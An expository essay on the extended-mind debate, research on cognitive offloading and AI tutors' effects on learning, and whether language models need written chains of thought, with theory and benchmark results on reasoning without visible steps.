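### Whether a connection makes a thing a part

Adams and Aizawa open *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* with a joke in which Clark is asked why the pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4 and answers that it was coupled to the mathematician. Two things are coupled when they act closely on each other. Adams and Aizawa object that this does not make one part of the other. A nerve, for example, is coupled to the muscle it makes contract but is not part of that muscle. They call the mistake of treating coupled things as parts of each other the "coupling-constitution fallacy".

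Adams and Aizawa think that whether something can be part of a mind depends on its own nature, and they propose two marks of cognition. The first is that cognitive states have "non-derived content", meaning that they are about something without relying on convention. A thought about dogs has this kind of content, whereas the word "dog" and the writing in Otto's notebook have meaning only by convention. The second is that the brain processes information in characteristic ways, some of which psychologists have stated as laws of memory. Tools share no such principles. A piece of string, a rock and a DVD player work so differently that a science of brains plus tools would have no single subject. They present this as a conclusion from current evidence, and admit that psychology has no settled theory of what makes a process cognitive.

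In a reply in the same volume, Clark changes the joke to ask why a neuron in a monkey's visual cortex thought there was a spiral, and answers that it was coupled to the monkey. This is just as absurd, yet the neuron is part of the system that sees the spiral. Parts of a mind do not have to think, so the pencil's failure to think does not rule it out as a part. Clark also imagines Martians whose brains store exact images of pages they have seen, which they can call up and read later. Most people would call this memory, although the stored words mean something only by convention, as Otto's do.

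The Martian example is a good answer to the demand that every part of a mind have non-derived content. The neuron example shows only that a part of a mind need not think, which leaves open whether the notebook is a part. A reviewer of *The Extended Mind* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds Clark's reading of Adams and Aizawa uncharitable, because their main point was that integration with a brain is not enough. But Adams and Aizawa also need some kind of connection. Even if a piece of brain tissue is suitable material for a mind, something must settle whose mind it belongs to, and Clark asks what that could be if not coupling.

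### Embedded cognition as a cheaper explanation

Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, offers a rival account called embedded cognition, in which people's thinking depends very heavily on objects around them, often in surprising ways, but happens entirely within the body. Otto's notebook is then a tool he uses to think. Rupert argues that this explains the same behaviour without changing what anyone means by a mind, so scientists should prefer it unless the extended account explains something more. Even if nobody can understand Otto without the notebook, it need not be part of his mind. Historians cannot fully understand the German invasion of Poland without knowing about the German economy of the 1920s, but that economy was not part of the invasion.

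Rupert also argues that the thesis counts far too much as belief. For anyone with a telephone, directory enquiries is always available, easy to reach and trusted, so by the first three conditions Otto would already believe the correct phone number of every listed person. Clark and Chalmers can rule this out with the fourth condition, since Otto has never consciously accepted those numbers. But conscious acceptance happens inside the person, so relying on it gives the brain a special status and makes it natural to call the notebook a tool.

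The rest of Rupert's case comes from experiments on memory. In one kind, people learn a list of married couples, such as John and Sally, and are then told that everyone has divorced and remarried. They learn the new couples more slowly than the old ones because the old pairs interfere. Someone who writes both lists in a notebook doesn't have this problem. In another experiment, Samuel Bobrow and Gordon Bower asked people to remember pairs of words such as "cow" and "ball". Those who made up their own sentence linking the words remembered them better than those who read one, such as "The cow chased the ball". Words written in a notebook can be looked up equally well whoever made up the sentence. Rupert concludes that a category of "memory" broad enough to include both brains and notebooks would be of little use to psychologists.

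These differences are real, but Clark's defenders deny that they refute the thesis. The philosopher Mark Rowlands says critics have misread the parity principle as a test of how closely an outside object resembles a brain. In *Breaking the Waves*, the philosopher Michael Wheeler explains that the intended test is to imagine a person with something inside their head that works exactly like the notebook, and to consider what we would say about that person. Such a person would never confuse John's two wives, and most people would probably still say that the person remembered the wives.

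Wheeler then asks what justifies that verdict. Clark appeals to common sense, in which people recognise a belief by what it leads a person to do. Wheeler doubts that common sense supports Clark. If Darwin were alive today and creationists stole the notebook with his sketch of the tree of life, some people would be appalled, but they would not think the thieves had taken a piece of Darwin's mind.

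### Inner and outer parts that do different work

A later version of the thesis does not depend on notebooks working like brains. Sutton, in *Exograms and Interdisciplinarity*, calls the original arguments the "first wave" and proposes a second, based on complementarity. Sutton draws on Merlin Donald's contrast between memories in the brain, which blend and change, and written records, which do not. On the second-wave view, the two work so well together because they differ in this way, so one should expect the differences that Rupert lists. Menary (2010), in *Cognitive Integration and the Extended Mind*, similarly argues that inner and outer parts combine into one cognitive whole. In *Attacking The Bounds of Cognition*, Menary argues that the disagreement is over whether handling external symbols is itself a cognitive process or only an aid to one.

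Sutton's best example is Evelyn Tribble's study of the Globe and other London theatres around 1600. Companies put on a new play about every fortnight. Between 1594 and 1597, the actor Edward Alleyn had to master about 71 roles, more than 50 of them new. Actors had sheets with brief cues rather than the full text, and a large "plot", probably on a wall, that listed entrances but not exits. Scholars had long been puzzled that these documents were so incomplete. Tribble argues that nobody needed a complete record, because the cues, the plot, the layout of the stage, the verse and the other actors each supplied part of what an actor needed at the right moment.

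This account of how the actors managed is convincing, and a historian who asked only how much one actor could memorise could easily miss it. But Wheeler points out that it does not settle where the actors' minds ended. Someone who favours embedded cognition can accept every detail and still say that the actors did their thinking in their heads, with help from the plot on the wall. The more the inner and outer parts differ, the easier it is to call only the inner part cognitive. Wheeler thinks the burden of proof lies with the extended view, because the assumption that thinking happens in the head has served cognitive science well.

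### Syllogisms solved with circles or sentences

Theiner (2007), in *Where Syllogistic Reasoning Happens*, tries to break this tie with a classroom example based on Keith Stenning's research, which found that students differ in whether they learn logic better from diagrams or from sentences. One student solves syllogisms by drawing circles and another by applying rules to written formulas.

Given the premises that all poets are readers and that some readers are sailors, the first student draws one diagram for each premise and puts a cross wherever there must be somebody. In the first diagram, the poets' circle lies inside the readers' circle and has a cross in it. In the second, the circles for readers and sailors overlap, with a cross in the overlap. The student then combines the diagrams by placing one readers' circle on the other and letting the remaining circles overlap as much as the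 premises allow. The sailors' circle cuts through the poets' circle, so the first cross could belong on either side of the line, and the student rubs it out. The poets' circle cuts through the overlap between readers and sailors, so the student rubs out the second cross too. A conclusion would have followed if a cross had survived, but none did, so nothing follows about poets and sailors.

Suppose one student solves a syllogism by drawing circles and another by writing formulas. The first student's brain detects overlaps and dividing lines, as it would with hoops on a table, while the second's matches the shapes of symbols. Theiner argues that neither process, taken alone, is about logic, and that the two have little in common. Yet both students are doing syllogisms. According to Theiner, they share what is on the paper, since the circles and the formulas represent the same logical relations.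 If those marks make the activity logical reasoning, they are part of the reasoning.

The argument depends on the claim that nothing in the students' heads is about poets and sailors, which Theiner supports with theories of meaning rather than an experiment. A defender of embedded cognition could reply that a student who knows what the circles stand for has thoughts about poets as well as about circles. Students who have practised enough to imagine the circles also pose a problem for Theiner, because they have no marks on paper. Theiner answers by reversing the parity principle, so that a process that counts as reasoning on paper still counts when a person learns to do it mentally.

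In practice, the thesis means that researchers study the student and the notation together. Circles, for instance, make some mistakes impossible, because a point must lie either inside a circle or outside it. But Larkin and Simon compared lists with diagrams in much the same way without deciding whether the diagram was part of anyone's mind.

### What depends on the answer

No known experiment distinguishes a part of the mind from something the mind strongly depends on. Clark and Chalmers note that taking away an external component impairs a person as removing part of the brain would, but embedded cognition, the view that the mind only depends on such components, predicts the same impairment. The choice between the two views may still matter when people give credit, set tests or judge harm.

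If the notebook is part of Otto's memory, he may know the museum's address before he looks it up, and deserve the same credit as Inga for knowing it. In *Extended Cognition and Propositional Memory*, Carter and Kallestrup argue that both sides of the debate have overlooked the problems that cases like Otto's create for theories of knowledge from memory.

Examiners can decide whether to allow notes without saying where the mind ends. Clark and Chalmers agree that the abilities people carry everywhere are of interest in their own right, and an examiner who wants to measure those abilities can ban notes. An examiner who wants to know how well somebody will do a job can allow notes. This answers the worry that banning notes removes part of the candidate.

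Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with a person's surroundings could sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. On this view, burning Otto's notebook would be closer to assault than to property damage. It would still be a grave wrong on the embedded view, because Otto would be lost without the notebook. How much he depends on it probably matters more to the seriousness of the act than which theory is right.

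In 1998, Clark and Chalmers thought that the internet would usually fail their conditions for being part of a person's mind. Clark has since become more hopeful about generative AI. In a 2025 article, *Extending Minds with Generative AI*, Clark argued that humans naturally build hybrid thinking systems out of brains and tools. In an interview quoted by the education writer Stephen Downes, Clark said he expects people to get used to extending their minds with more personalised AI.

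An AI assistant that only stored and returned its user's own notes would be much like Otto's notebook. One that answers new questions is more like directory enquiries, because the user has never seen the answers. Without the fourth condition, people who trusted a chatbot completely would count as already believing everything it would tell them, including its mistakes.

Automatic trust also carries risks. New Scientist describes a 2019 study at the University of Waterloo in Canada, in which volunteers typed out a list of words to help themselves remember it. When the researchers slipped in an extra word, the volunteers were highly confident that it had been on the original list. In the same article, Clark worries that a power cut or cyberattack could suddenly deprive people of services they have come to think with.

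*Generative midtended cognition* (2024), which appeared before Clark's article, questions whether "extended" is the right word and proposes a separate category, "midtended" cognition, for activities such as drawing and writing in which the software supplies part of what a person expresses. The risks it discusses include a loss of authenticity and a decline in creative ability. Otto's notebook raises much less concern about authenticity, because he wrote the address himself. If a writer accepts a sentence that the software suggested, it could from then on count as the writer's own belief under Clark and Chalmers's conditions, no matter how little of it the writer thought of.

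## What people gain and lose by relying on aids

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, written in the fourth century BC, Socrates tells a story about the invention of writing. The god Theuth offers it to Thamus, the king of Egypt, and promises that it will make people wiser and improve their memories. But Thamus thinks people who trust written marks will stop using their memories and become forgetful, and that they will seem to know a great deal while knowing very little.

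Psychologists can test both of Thamus's claims. If he was right, people who rely on a record should remember less when they lose it, and they should overestimate what they know. The tests measure whether people with healthy memories, who could have managed without notes, are worse off for using them. The results do not depend on whether Otto's notebook is part of his mind.

### When people choose an aid

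In 2016 the psychologists Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert proposed that people decide whether to offload mental work onto an aid by judging their own abilities. In their model, which Skulmowski (2023) summarises in *The Cognitive Architecture of Digital Externalization*, a person estimates how well they would do with and without an aid, chooses whether to use it, then notices the result and lets it influence the next choice. The estimate can be wrong, so people may write down things they would have remembered and rely on memory for things they will forget.

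Difficulty has the clearest effect on whether people use an aid. Chiappe, Vu and Tornquist (2025), in *The role of short-term memory, type of practice and metacognitive judgments*, had people listen to sets of two to ten letters and then report them, sometimes with the option of writing them down. People wrote more often as the sets got longer, and writing improved their accuracy most on the long sets. Habit also mattered, as many of those who had practised on difficult sets kept writing even when the sets were short enough to remember easily.

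People also decide whether to use aids based on how good they think their memories are. According to *Take a load off*, Annika Boldt and Sam Gilbert found that people's confidence influenced this choice more than their actual memory did. Participants were generally underconfident and used aids more than they needed to, whereas older adults tend to be overconfident and use aids too little. But in *Individual differences in prospective and retrospective memory offloading*, Richmond, Burnett and colleagues found that confidence did not predict who would use aids.

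The effort of reaching an aid also matters. In *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021) had 172 people copy patterns on a computer from a model they could open and close. Opening the model took extra time for about half of them. Everyone then took an unannounced memory test.

| | Model free to open | Opening cost time |
|---|---|---|
| Times opened per pattern | 3.6 | 2.3 |
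| Seconds spent studying it at first | 14.0 | 20.1 |
| Items copied correctly in the first round | 5.5 | 7.2 |
| Seconds to finish a pattern | 49 | 55 |
| Memory score for the items | 10.55 | 10.93 |

People with free access finished sooner and made no more errors, but they remembered less. Thamus predicted this loss, though it was only about 3%. In a later experiment by the same group, the loss was smaller among people who knew a memory test was coming.

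### How much notes help

*Meta-analytic investigations of the effect of cognitive offloading on memory-based task performance* (Burnett and Richmond, 2025) combined the results of many such experiments in two analyses, one of average performance and one of how much scores differed between people.

Aids improved average performance more when experimenters made everyone use them than when people could choose. This may simply be because people who can choose leave some items to memory, which lowers the average benefit. It could also be because they choose badly. The benefit was also larger in experiments that tested the same people with and without the aid than in those that compared separate groups.

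The second analysis found that aids make people's scores more alike. Suppose three people can remember five, seven and nine letters out of ten. If all three write the letters down, they will all report about ten, so an examiner who allows notes will learn less about whose memory is better. Scores converged more for adults than for children, and more when people had to remember to do something later, such as taking a pill, than when they had to recall information.

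Aids can make performance on a simple task nearly perfect. In an experiment in *Reduced relational and item-specific processing in cognitive offloading*, people who had written down two lists of words and could look at them later retrieved an average of 19.98 words from one and 20 from the other. Age seems to matter little. *Just write it down*, an earlier experiment by Burnett and Richmond, found a similar benefit in 62 young adults and 32 older ones. Evidence on whether working memory capacity affects the benefit is mixed, but Richmond and colleagues found that people with a smaller capacity gained more from aids.

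Storing some material externally, such as by writing it down, can also help people remember other material, presumably because they have less to hold in mind. Chen, Allen and colleagues (2026) cite experiments that found this effect in *The Relationship Between Cognitive Offloading and the Transient Information Effect*. But they point out that most offloading experiments use lists of letters, words or locations. The meta-analyses therefore measure how much notes help people remember, and provide little evidence about how much notes help them reason.

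### When the notes disappear

Richmond and Taylor (2025), in *The benefits and potential costs of cognitive offloading for retrospective information*, conclude from laboratory studies that people who unexpectedly lose their notes do worse than people who relied on memory from the start. Part of the reason is that people study less when they expect to have notes. In an experiment by Megan Kelly and Evan Risko, described in *The effect of learning strategies on offloading decisions in response recall*, people spent much less time studying a list of words when they expected to have it in front of them later.

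Losing notes may also cause other problems. *Let it go*, which concerns people whose reliable reminders stopped without warning, points out that a drop in performance does not prove that they had stored less. They may have learned to wait for the reminder as their cue to remember, or the surprise may have disrupted their performance. In the experiment with the two word lists, people were then tested on a third list without the written copy. Those who had been using their lists produced an average of 2.6 words that were not on the third list, compared with 1.15 for those who had not.

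Relying on aids also harms some kinds of memory more than others. Skulmowski reviews experiments in which offloading did little harm to people's memory for the gist of a list or for distinctive items. In one experiment, people who played a card game with notes forgot where the cards were but remembered other things about them as well as people who played without notes. Leaving the locations to the notes is sensible as long as the notes remain available.

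So Thamus was right that people remember less of what they write down. He also feared that their memories would weaken from lack of exercise, but these experiments do not show that. People put less effort into remembering particular items because they expected not to need to, and warning them about the test reduced the loss. Most of the experiments lasted less than an hour.

### Storing, rearranging and answering

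A shopping list stores information. A diagram or a set of movable pieces rearranges a problem so that people can see the next step, but they still have to take it. A calculator or a chatbot can return the answer. Many tools do more than one of these jobs, and a chatbot can do all three. Risko told TIME (2026) that AI is "starting to creep into the things we thought were cognitively ours", such as analysing information and making decisions.

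If people lose whatever abilities they stop practising, they should lose more by relying on aids that give answers than on aids that only store information. Someone who uses a shopping list misses practice at remembering what to buy, while someone who asks for the answer to an algebra problem misses practice at every step of solving it.

There is little evidence on aids that rearrange a problem, and it does not show that people lose more by relying on them than by relying on notes. Fansher and colleagues found in only one of two experiments that mental practice with the Tower of Hanoi prepared people for a harder puzzle better than practice on a screen. Results from children suggest a gain instead. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which nine- and ten-year-olds came to understand fractions better by handling physical objects. Children who train on an abacus eventually calculate without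 one. Such aids can apparently teach people a way of seeing a problem that they keep without the aid.

### Practising with an AI tutor

The best evidence on aids that give the answer comes from a high school in Turkey. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani et al. (2024) randomly assigned about fifty mathematics classes, with nearly a thousand pupils, to three groups. Some classes practised with only their books and notes. Others had GPT Base, a chatbot that worked much like the ordinary ChatGPT of the time. The rest had GPT Tutor, the same chatbot with instructions that included the correct solution and common mistakes, and told it to give hints without giving away the answer.

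In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the pupils practised and then took an exam without books or computers. Each exam problem resembled a practice problem. The scores are out of 1 and adjusted for earlier grades and other differences.

| | Practice | Exam without aids |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| GPT Base | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| GPT Tutor | 0.65 | 0.32 |

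Pupils with GPT Base scored 48% higher than the first group in practice and 17% lower in the exam. Pupils with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher in practice and about the same in the exam, so the hints neither harmed nor improved their learning.

Bastani and colleagues conclude that the pupils mostly used GPT Base as a crutch. Many simply asked it for the answer. Its mistakes might also explain the loss, since it was right only 51% of the time when the researchers asked it for the answers to the practice problems, far worse than current models would do. But then pupils should have done worst on exam problems that matched the practice problems it got wrong most often. The researchers found no such pattern for faulty reasoning, the most common kind of error, and only weak signs of one for arithmetic errors.

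Pupils with GPT Base did not notice that they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better in the exam, although they had not. This supports Thamus's other claim, that people with an aid overestimate what they know.

A later set of experiments ruled out wrong answers from the aid by using an AI assistant that already had the solutions. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave adults fraction problems to solve with or without this assistant. After about ten minutes the assistant disappeared without warning, and everyone was given three more problems to solve alone. In the first experiment, people who had had the assistant solved 57% of these, and the others solved 74%. But the comparison was unfair because Liu and colleagues had excluded people who solved fewer than three of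 the practice problems. This removed 43 people from the group without help and only six from the group with it, because the assistant could solve the problems for anyone.

The second experiment used a short test to select people before the assistant appeared. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%. At the end, people with the assistant described how they had used it.

| | People | Solved alone | Skipped |
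|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 277 | 77% | 7% |
| Used the assistant mainly for answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| Used it for hints or explanations | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Had it but did not use it | 37 | 89% | 7% |

All four groups had done about equally well on the initial test. However, people chose for themselves whether to ask for answers or hints, so those who asked for answers may have been less interested in the task. Their pay did not depend on getting problems right. Those who asked for answers also skipped more problems, which could mean they had become less willing to try. Because the test followed within seconds, it is hard to tell whether they had learned less or were briefly put off by having to work again.

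In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) varied the cost of asking for help with logic puzzles. People asked more often when help was cheaper, and once help was removed, those who had asked did worse than the others. Anyone who judged them by their scores with help would also have overestimated how well they could do alone.

These experiments are consistent with the idea that the loss depends on which part of the work the aid does. People who got answers lost some ability to solve similar problems, while people who got hints lost little or nothing. The Turkish pupils failed to learn a method, which is a greater loss than forgetting the items on a list because they could have used the method on many other problems.

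### Essays, summaries and explanations

The most widely reported study of AI and thinking provides much weaker evidence. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) used scalp electrodes to record brain activity while 54 people wrote essays in three sessions. Eighteen used a chatbot, eighteen a search engine and eighteen no tool. Chatbot users showed the weakest connections between brain areas, felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them. In a fourth session, with only 18 people, those who had used the chatbot wrote without it, and those who had used no tool switched to the chatbot.

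Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, calculate that the design needed about 159 participants. They also find that the original paper reports one result from the fourth session in opposite directions in two places, and does not clearly explain its correction for a very large number of comparisons. Weaker connections could reflect a change of strategy rather than less thinking. People can also hardly be expected to quote sentences they did not write.

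People who used a search engine quoted their essays as accurately as people who used no tool, and only the chatbot users did worse. Stanković and colleagues take this as evidence against a general harm from relying on tools. The result fits the distinction between using a tool to find material and having it write the material up, but the groups are too small for this to be strong evidence.

Larger experiments by Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun support the same distinction. People learned about a topic from either a web search or a chatbot's summary, then wrote advice to a friend without looking anything up. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) report in *Is AI making us stupid?* that the chatbot users spent less time learning and wrote shorter advice, which other people rated less helpful. Dolan (2026) reports in *Is AI making us stupid through cognitive offloading?* that this was true even when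 both groups had received the same facts. Searchers seem to have benefited from having to put the facts together themselves.

Writing an explanation forces people to think through the material. *The Effects of Writing on Learning in Science, Social Studies, and Mathematics* (Steve Graham, Sharlene Kiuhara and Meade MacKay, 2020) combined 56 experiments in which some pupils wrote about what they were studying and others spent the time on the same material without the extra writing. The writers learned more, by 0.30 standard deviations on average, which puts the average writer ahead of about 62% of the comparison group. An earlier meta-analysis of 48 school programmes, by Robert Bangert-Drowns, Marlene Hurley and Barbara Wilkinson (2004), found a smaller benefit. The benefit was greater in longer programmes and when tasks asked pupils to think about what they did and did not understand.

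The effect is modest, but it is the opposite of what Thamus predicted. Pupils who have to explain a definition discover which part they can't explain, which they can miss if they copy it into a notebook and stop thinking about it. Frankish's account of autostimulation gives a plausible reason, which is that pupils react to their own sentences as they would to somebody else's. They lose this benefit when a chatbot writes the explanation, even if its explanation is better.

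### Lost skills and lost abilities

Cash and colleagues separate skills, such as long division or flying an aircraft, from basic abilities, such as working memory and attention, which people use in almost everything they do. They are nearly certain that handing the practice of a skill to AI will harm the skill. For people who already have the skill, they cite a study of doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. In the three months before an AI detection tool arrived, the doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients. In the next three months they used the tool for some patients, and found adenomas in 22.4% of the others. This fall of a fifth is worrying, though something else may have changed between the two periods.

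Cash and colleagues are more optimistic about basic abilities. Training on one mental task rarely improves performance on others, as S.F.'s practice with digits showed. They argue that if exercise does so little to enlarge working memory, lack of exercise may do little to shrink it. This inference is reasonable, but nobody has tested it directly for AI. Cash and colleagues also acknowledge an exception, that years of schooling do seem to raise intelligence test scores a little. Years of avoiding the work that schools require might therefore lower them.

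Almost all the evidence on AI comes from tests taken within minutes of using it, including the experiments by Bastani, Liu and their colleagues, although the Turkish pupils had four sessions over a term. *A Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) found that only two of 22 recent AI studies included any part that lasted weeks. In one exception, a randomised trial by André Barcaui that Dolan describes, college students who had used a chatbot to research a presentation remembered significantly less about the topic 45 days later than students who had studied in the usual way.

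Other long-term evidence comes from records of what pupils chose to do. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) used millions of answers from a commercial mathematics platform, covering nearly three years after the release of ChatGPT. It compared problems that a chatbot can easily answer with problems that it can't, and supervised work with unsupervised work. It concluded that pupils spent less time on the problems and learned less from them.

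Three economists at Stockholm University and the University of Hong Kong followed 26,811 pupils in one Chinese county for 30 months. Zhang Yongyi's article on the study, *越会用 AI 的人，学习能力退化得越快* (2026), reports that pupils who used AI scored 18% higher on homework and 20% lower on closed-book monthly exams. The exam loss was 1.4 standard deviations, compared with about 0.2 (0.054 ÷ 0.277) in the Turkish experiment. Months of use could explain some of the difference, since pupils handed over more of their homework as time went on. But the Chinese pupils chose whether to use AI, and those already losing interest in school may have been the most eager to use it. The loss after five months of use fell from 25% in 2023 to 16% in 2025, perhaps because pupils and teachers were adapting.

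A longer experiment could separate these possibilities. Researchers would randomly assign pupils to a year of homework with no AI, with an AI that gives only hints, or with one that gives answers. They would test the pupils without help at the end, again some months later, and once more after a few hours of refresher practice. They would also measure working memory and reasoning at the start and the end.

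If pupils who had received answers caught up after a short refresher, they would have lost practice that is easy to make up. If they were still behind months later, they would have missed something that later lessons depend on. Only a drop on the tests of working memory and reasoning would suggest that the aid had weakened their general abilities, and a year might be too short to detect one. Younger children would need a separate trial, because they are still acquiring skills that adults already have and would only be neglecting.

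## Whether language models also need to write their reasoning down

Chatbots like the one the Turkish pupils used solve more hard problems when they write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. This resembles a person working on paper, so researchers can also use language models to examine the view that slow reasoning is fast recognition working through symbols. They can make a model answer without producing any symbols in between, which is impossible with people, who can still talk silently to themselves or picture marks when told not to write.

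### How a model computes one token

A language model extends a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Nearly all current models are transformers, neural networks that turn each token of the text so far into a long list of numbers and pass the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention adds information from the lists of earlier tokens to each list, and a further calculation then changes each list separately. After the last layer, the model gives a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the whole stack again.

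Engineers fix the number of layers in a language model before they train it. Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B has 64, and it uses the same 64 for each token whether the question is 2 + 2 or a page of algebra. A layer does an enormous number of operations at once. But if each step of a calculation needs the result of the step before, the steps have to happen in successive layers, so the number of layers limits how many steps the model can do. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) describes transformers as computing a vast amount in parallel but only a little in series, and gives this imbalance as the reason for written steps.

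A small puzzle shows the difference that writing makes. These six arrows form two separate paths:

```
F→B   D→E   C→F   E→G   A→D   B→H
```

The task is to follow the arrows from A to the end of the path. A leads to D, D to E, and E to G, where the path stops. A model that writes "D, E, G" needs one lookup for each letter, because once "E" is in the text, it only has to find the arrow that starts at E. The work per token stays the same however long the path is. A model that answers without writing the steps has to do all the lookups in a single pass through its layers.

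A language model can process several arrows in the same layer. While one part of a layer joins A to D, other parts can join D to E and E to G, and the next layer can join these pieces into longer ones. *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks* (2025) calculates that the longest path a model could follow this way grows between twofold and threefold with each extra layer. Even if the length only doubles, twelve layers would be enough for about 2,000 arrows (2¹¹ = 2,048), so a fixed number of layers is in principle less of a limit than it sounds.

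Trained models do much worse than that. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *No Global Plan in Chain-of-Thought*, had Qwen3 models answer directly whether two points lay on the same loop of arrows, and whether a digit occurred an odd or even number of times in a list. The models were about as accurate as guessing. Similarly, in an older result reported in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), the success rate of Codex, a 2021 model for writing code, fell by a factor of two to three with every extra operation in a chain.

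### What written steps add in theory

Computer scientists have proved limits on what transformers can compute with and without written steps. *Let Me Think!* (2025) explains the basic result, that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and no written steps can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that can be solved by circuits of simple gates, each of which switches on when enough of its inputs are on. A circuit may have a great many gates, but the number of gates between input and output stays the same however long the input gets.

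Following arrows appears to be outside this class. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) proves this for puzzles like the one above, with two paths of equal length, assuming a standard conjecture about circuits. Making the model wider probably doesn't help, because *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that the necessary width would grow impossibly fast. Written steps help, but only if there are enough of them.

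| Written steps allowed | What a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only what shallow circuits can |
| A number that grows with the logarithm of the input's length (about 10 for 1,000 tokens) | Still only what shallow circuits can |
| A number proportional to the input's length | Anything that needs one reading of the input and a fixed number of internal states, such as the order of five cups after a long list of swaps |
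| A number that grows as a power of the input's length, such as its square | Everything an ordinary computer can do in a time that also grows as a power of the length |
| Unlimited | Everything any computer can do |

The second row comes from *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, and the third and fourth from Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023). *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) briefly summarizes the fourth row's result. For the last row, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that the proofs have the model imitate a Turing machine, using the tokens it has written to track the machine's state and tape contents. Alan Turing devised the machine in 1936 as an abstract description of a clerk calculating on paper, so the model in these proofs uses its tokens much as the clerk uses paper.

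These results concern inputs that grow without limit, so they don't establish how long a path a particular 64-layer model can follow. They also show only that a suitable model exists, and Merrill and Sabharwal warn that training may not find it. The odd-or-even task illustrates this gap. A shallow circuit can solve it using gates that respond to the number of active inputs, yet the Qwen3 models did no better than chance.

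*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) closes part of the gap by proving that, however engineers train a model, replacing its chain of thought with filler or a restatement of the question limits its accuracy to a ceiling that depends on the task. On the most serial tasks, that ceiling is the accuracy of guessing. Small transformers trained on problems of the same type as the five cups matched the predictions. They were always right with a chain, at every input length, and fell to chance when the experimenters erased it. The proof also requires the useful steps to build on one another, but people need not be able to read them.

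### What the written steps do

Rumelhart and colleagues' 1986 account predicts that a long calculation needs no plan, because each written result prompts the next step. To look for a plan inside the models, Xu and colleagues trained small add-on networks to predict the final answer from the model's internal numbers at each point in its chain of thought. In the odd-or-even task, the networks' accuracy stayed around 50% while the model was counting and exceeded 90% only after the last digit. In the loop task, the networks could predict the answer only once the model had written out a complete path or loop.

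On questions that depend mostly on common knowledge, by contrast, the internal numbers often contained a hint of the answer from the beginning, but this hint was less accurate than either a direct answer or the answer after written steps. Xu and colleagues conclude that models mostly work out the next step and little beyond it, which is close to what the symbol view proposes for people. The method limits this evidence, since an add-on network can miss a plan that the model stores in a form the network was not trained to detect.

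Many written steps are also unnecessary. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports research from Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, in which 30% to 60% of the steps that open models wrote on mathematics questions had hardly any effect on their answers. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* describes models that keep writing after the final answer can already be predicted from their internal numbers. Stopping them at that point saved up to 68% of the tokens with little loss of accuracy. How often the models kept writing in this way depended on the difficulty of the task.

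These findings are compatible with the theorems. A chain of thought adds nothing when the model can solve a problem in a single pass, much as an adult gains nothing by writing out 7 × 8 as a column of sevens. It matters for problems that are too long for a single pass, and that limit depends on the model.

### How much fits into an answer without steps

Researchers first measured how well models reason without writing down their steps by using fairly easy problems. In *Beyond Chains of Thought*, Hagendorff and Fabi (2025) had models indicate their answer by the language they started their reply in. For example, a model had to reply in French if 4 + 7 was greater than 2 + 5 and in English if it was not, so it had to do the comparison before producing its first word. GPT-4.5, the best of 18 models, was right on about 75% of 4,000 items, and the weakest on about 12%. Hagendorff and Fabi could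 not rule out that some models used shortcuts.

In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould, Woodruff and their co-authors tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks that included mathematics, coding and general knowledge. They used prompts and output restrictions to keep the models from writing any reasoning before answering. They then estimated how long each question takes a person with a calculator, pencil and paper, and fitted a curve for each model relating that time to its success rate. A model's time horizon is the time at which its curve crosses 50%.

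GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes. Across the 14 models, the horizon doubled every 373 days, though the data are consistent with anything from 167 to 691 days. The researchers also measured difficulty without using human times, by finding the smallest number of reasoning tokens with which o3-mini, an OpenAI model from early 2025, answered each question correctly. GPT-5.5, without writing any steps, got half the questions right at a difficulty where o3-mini needed about 1,500 tokens. Later models can evidently do in a few passes what earlier ones had to write out, which resembles how practice turns a person's sequence of steps into a single familiar unit.

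The three minutes are a rough figure. The researchers had measured human times for some benchmarks, ran small trials for others, and used estimates by another model, Claude Opus 4.7, for the rest. Some questions test recall, which needs no chain of steps, and a person spends part of the three minutes reading the question and pressing calculator keys. On the other hand, the ban on written steps is unusual for models trained to write them, and may have made some perform worse than they could.

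Models that write steps and use tools can do much longer tasks. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, reported in November 2026 that public models succeed half the time on tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours. That is more than 500 times as long as GPT-5.5's three minutes, but METR's tasks are largely in software, and the models it tested are newer and can run programs and see the results, so written reasoning accounts for only part of the gap. The trends are easier to compare. Ward and colleagues cite an earlier doubling time of 182 days for models that write steps, about half their own figure, and note that the two trends separated after GPT-4. They think most of the improvement since then has come from written reasoning.

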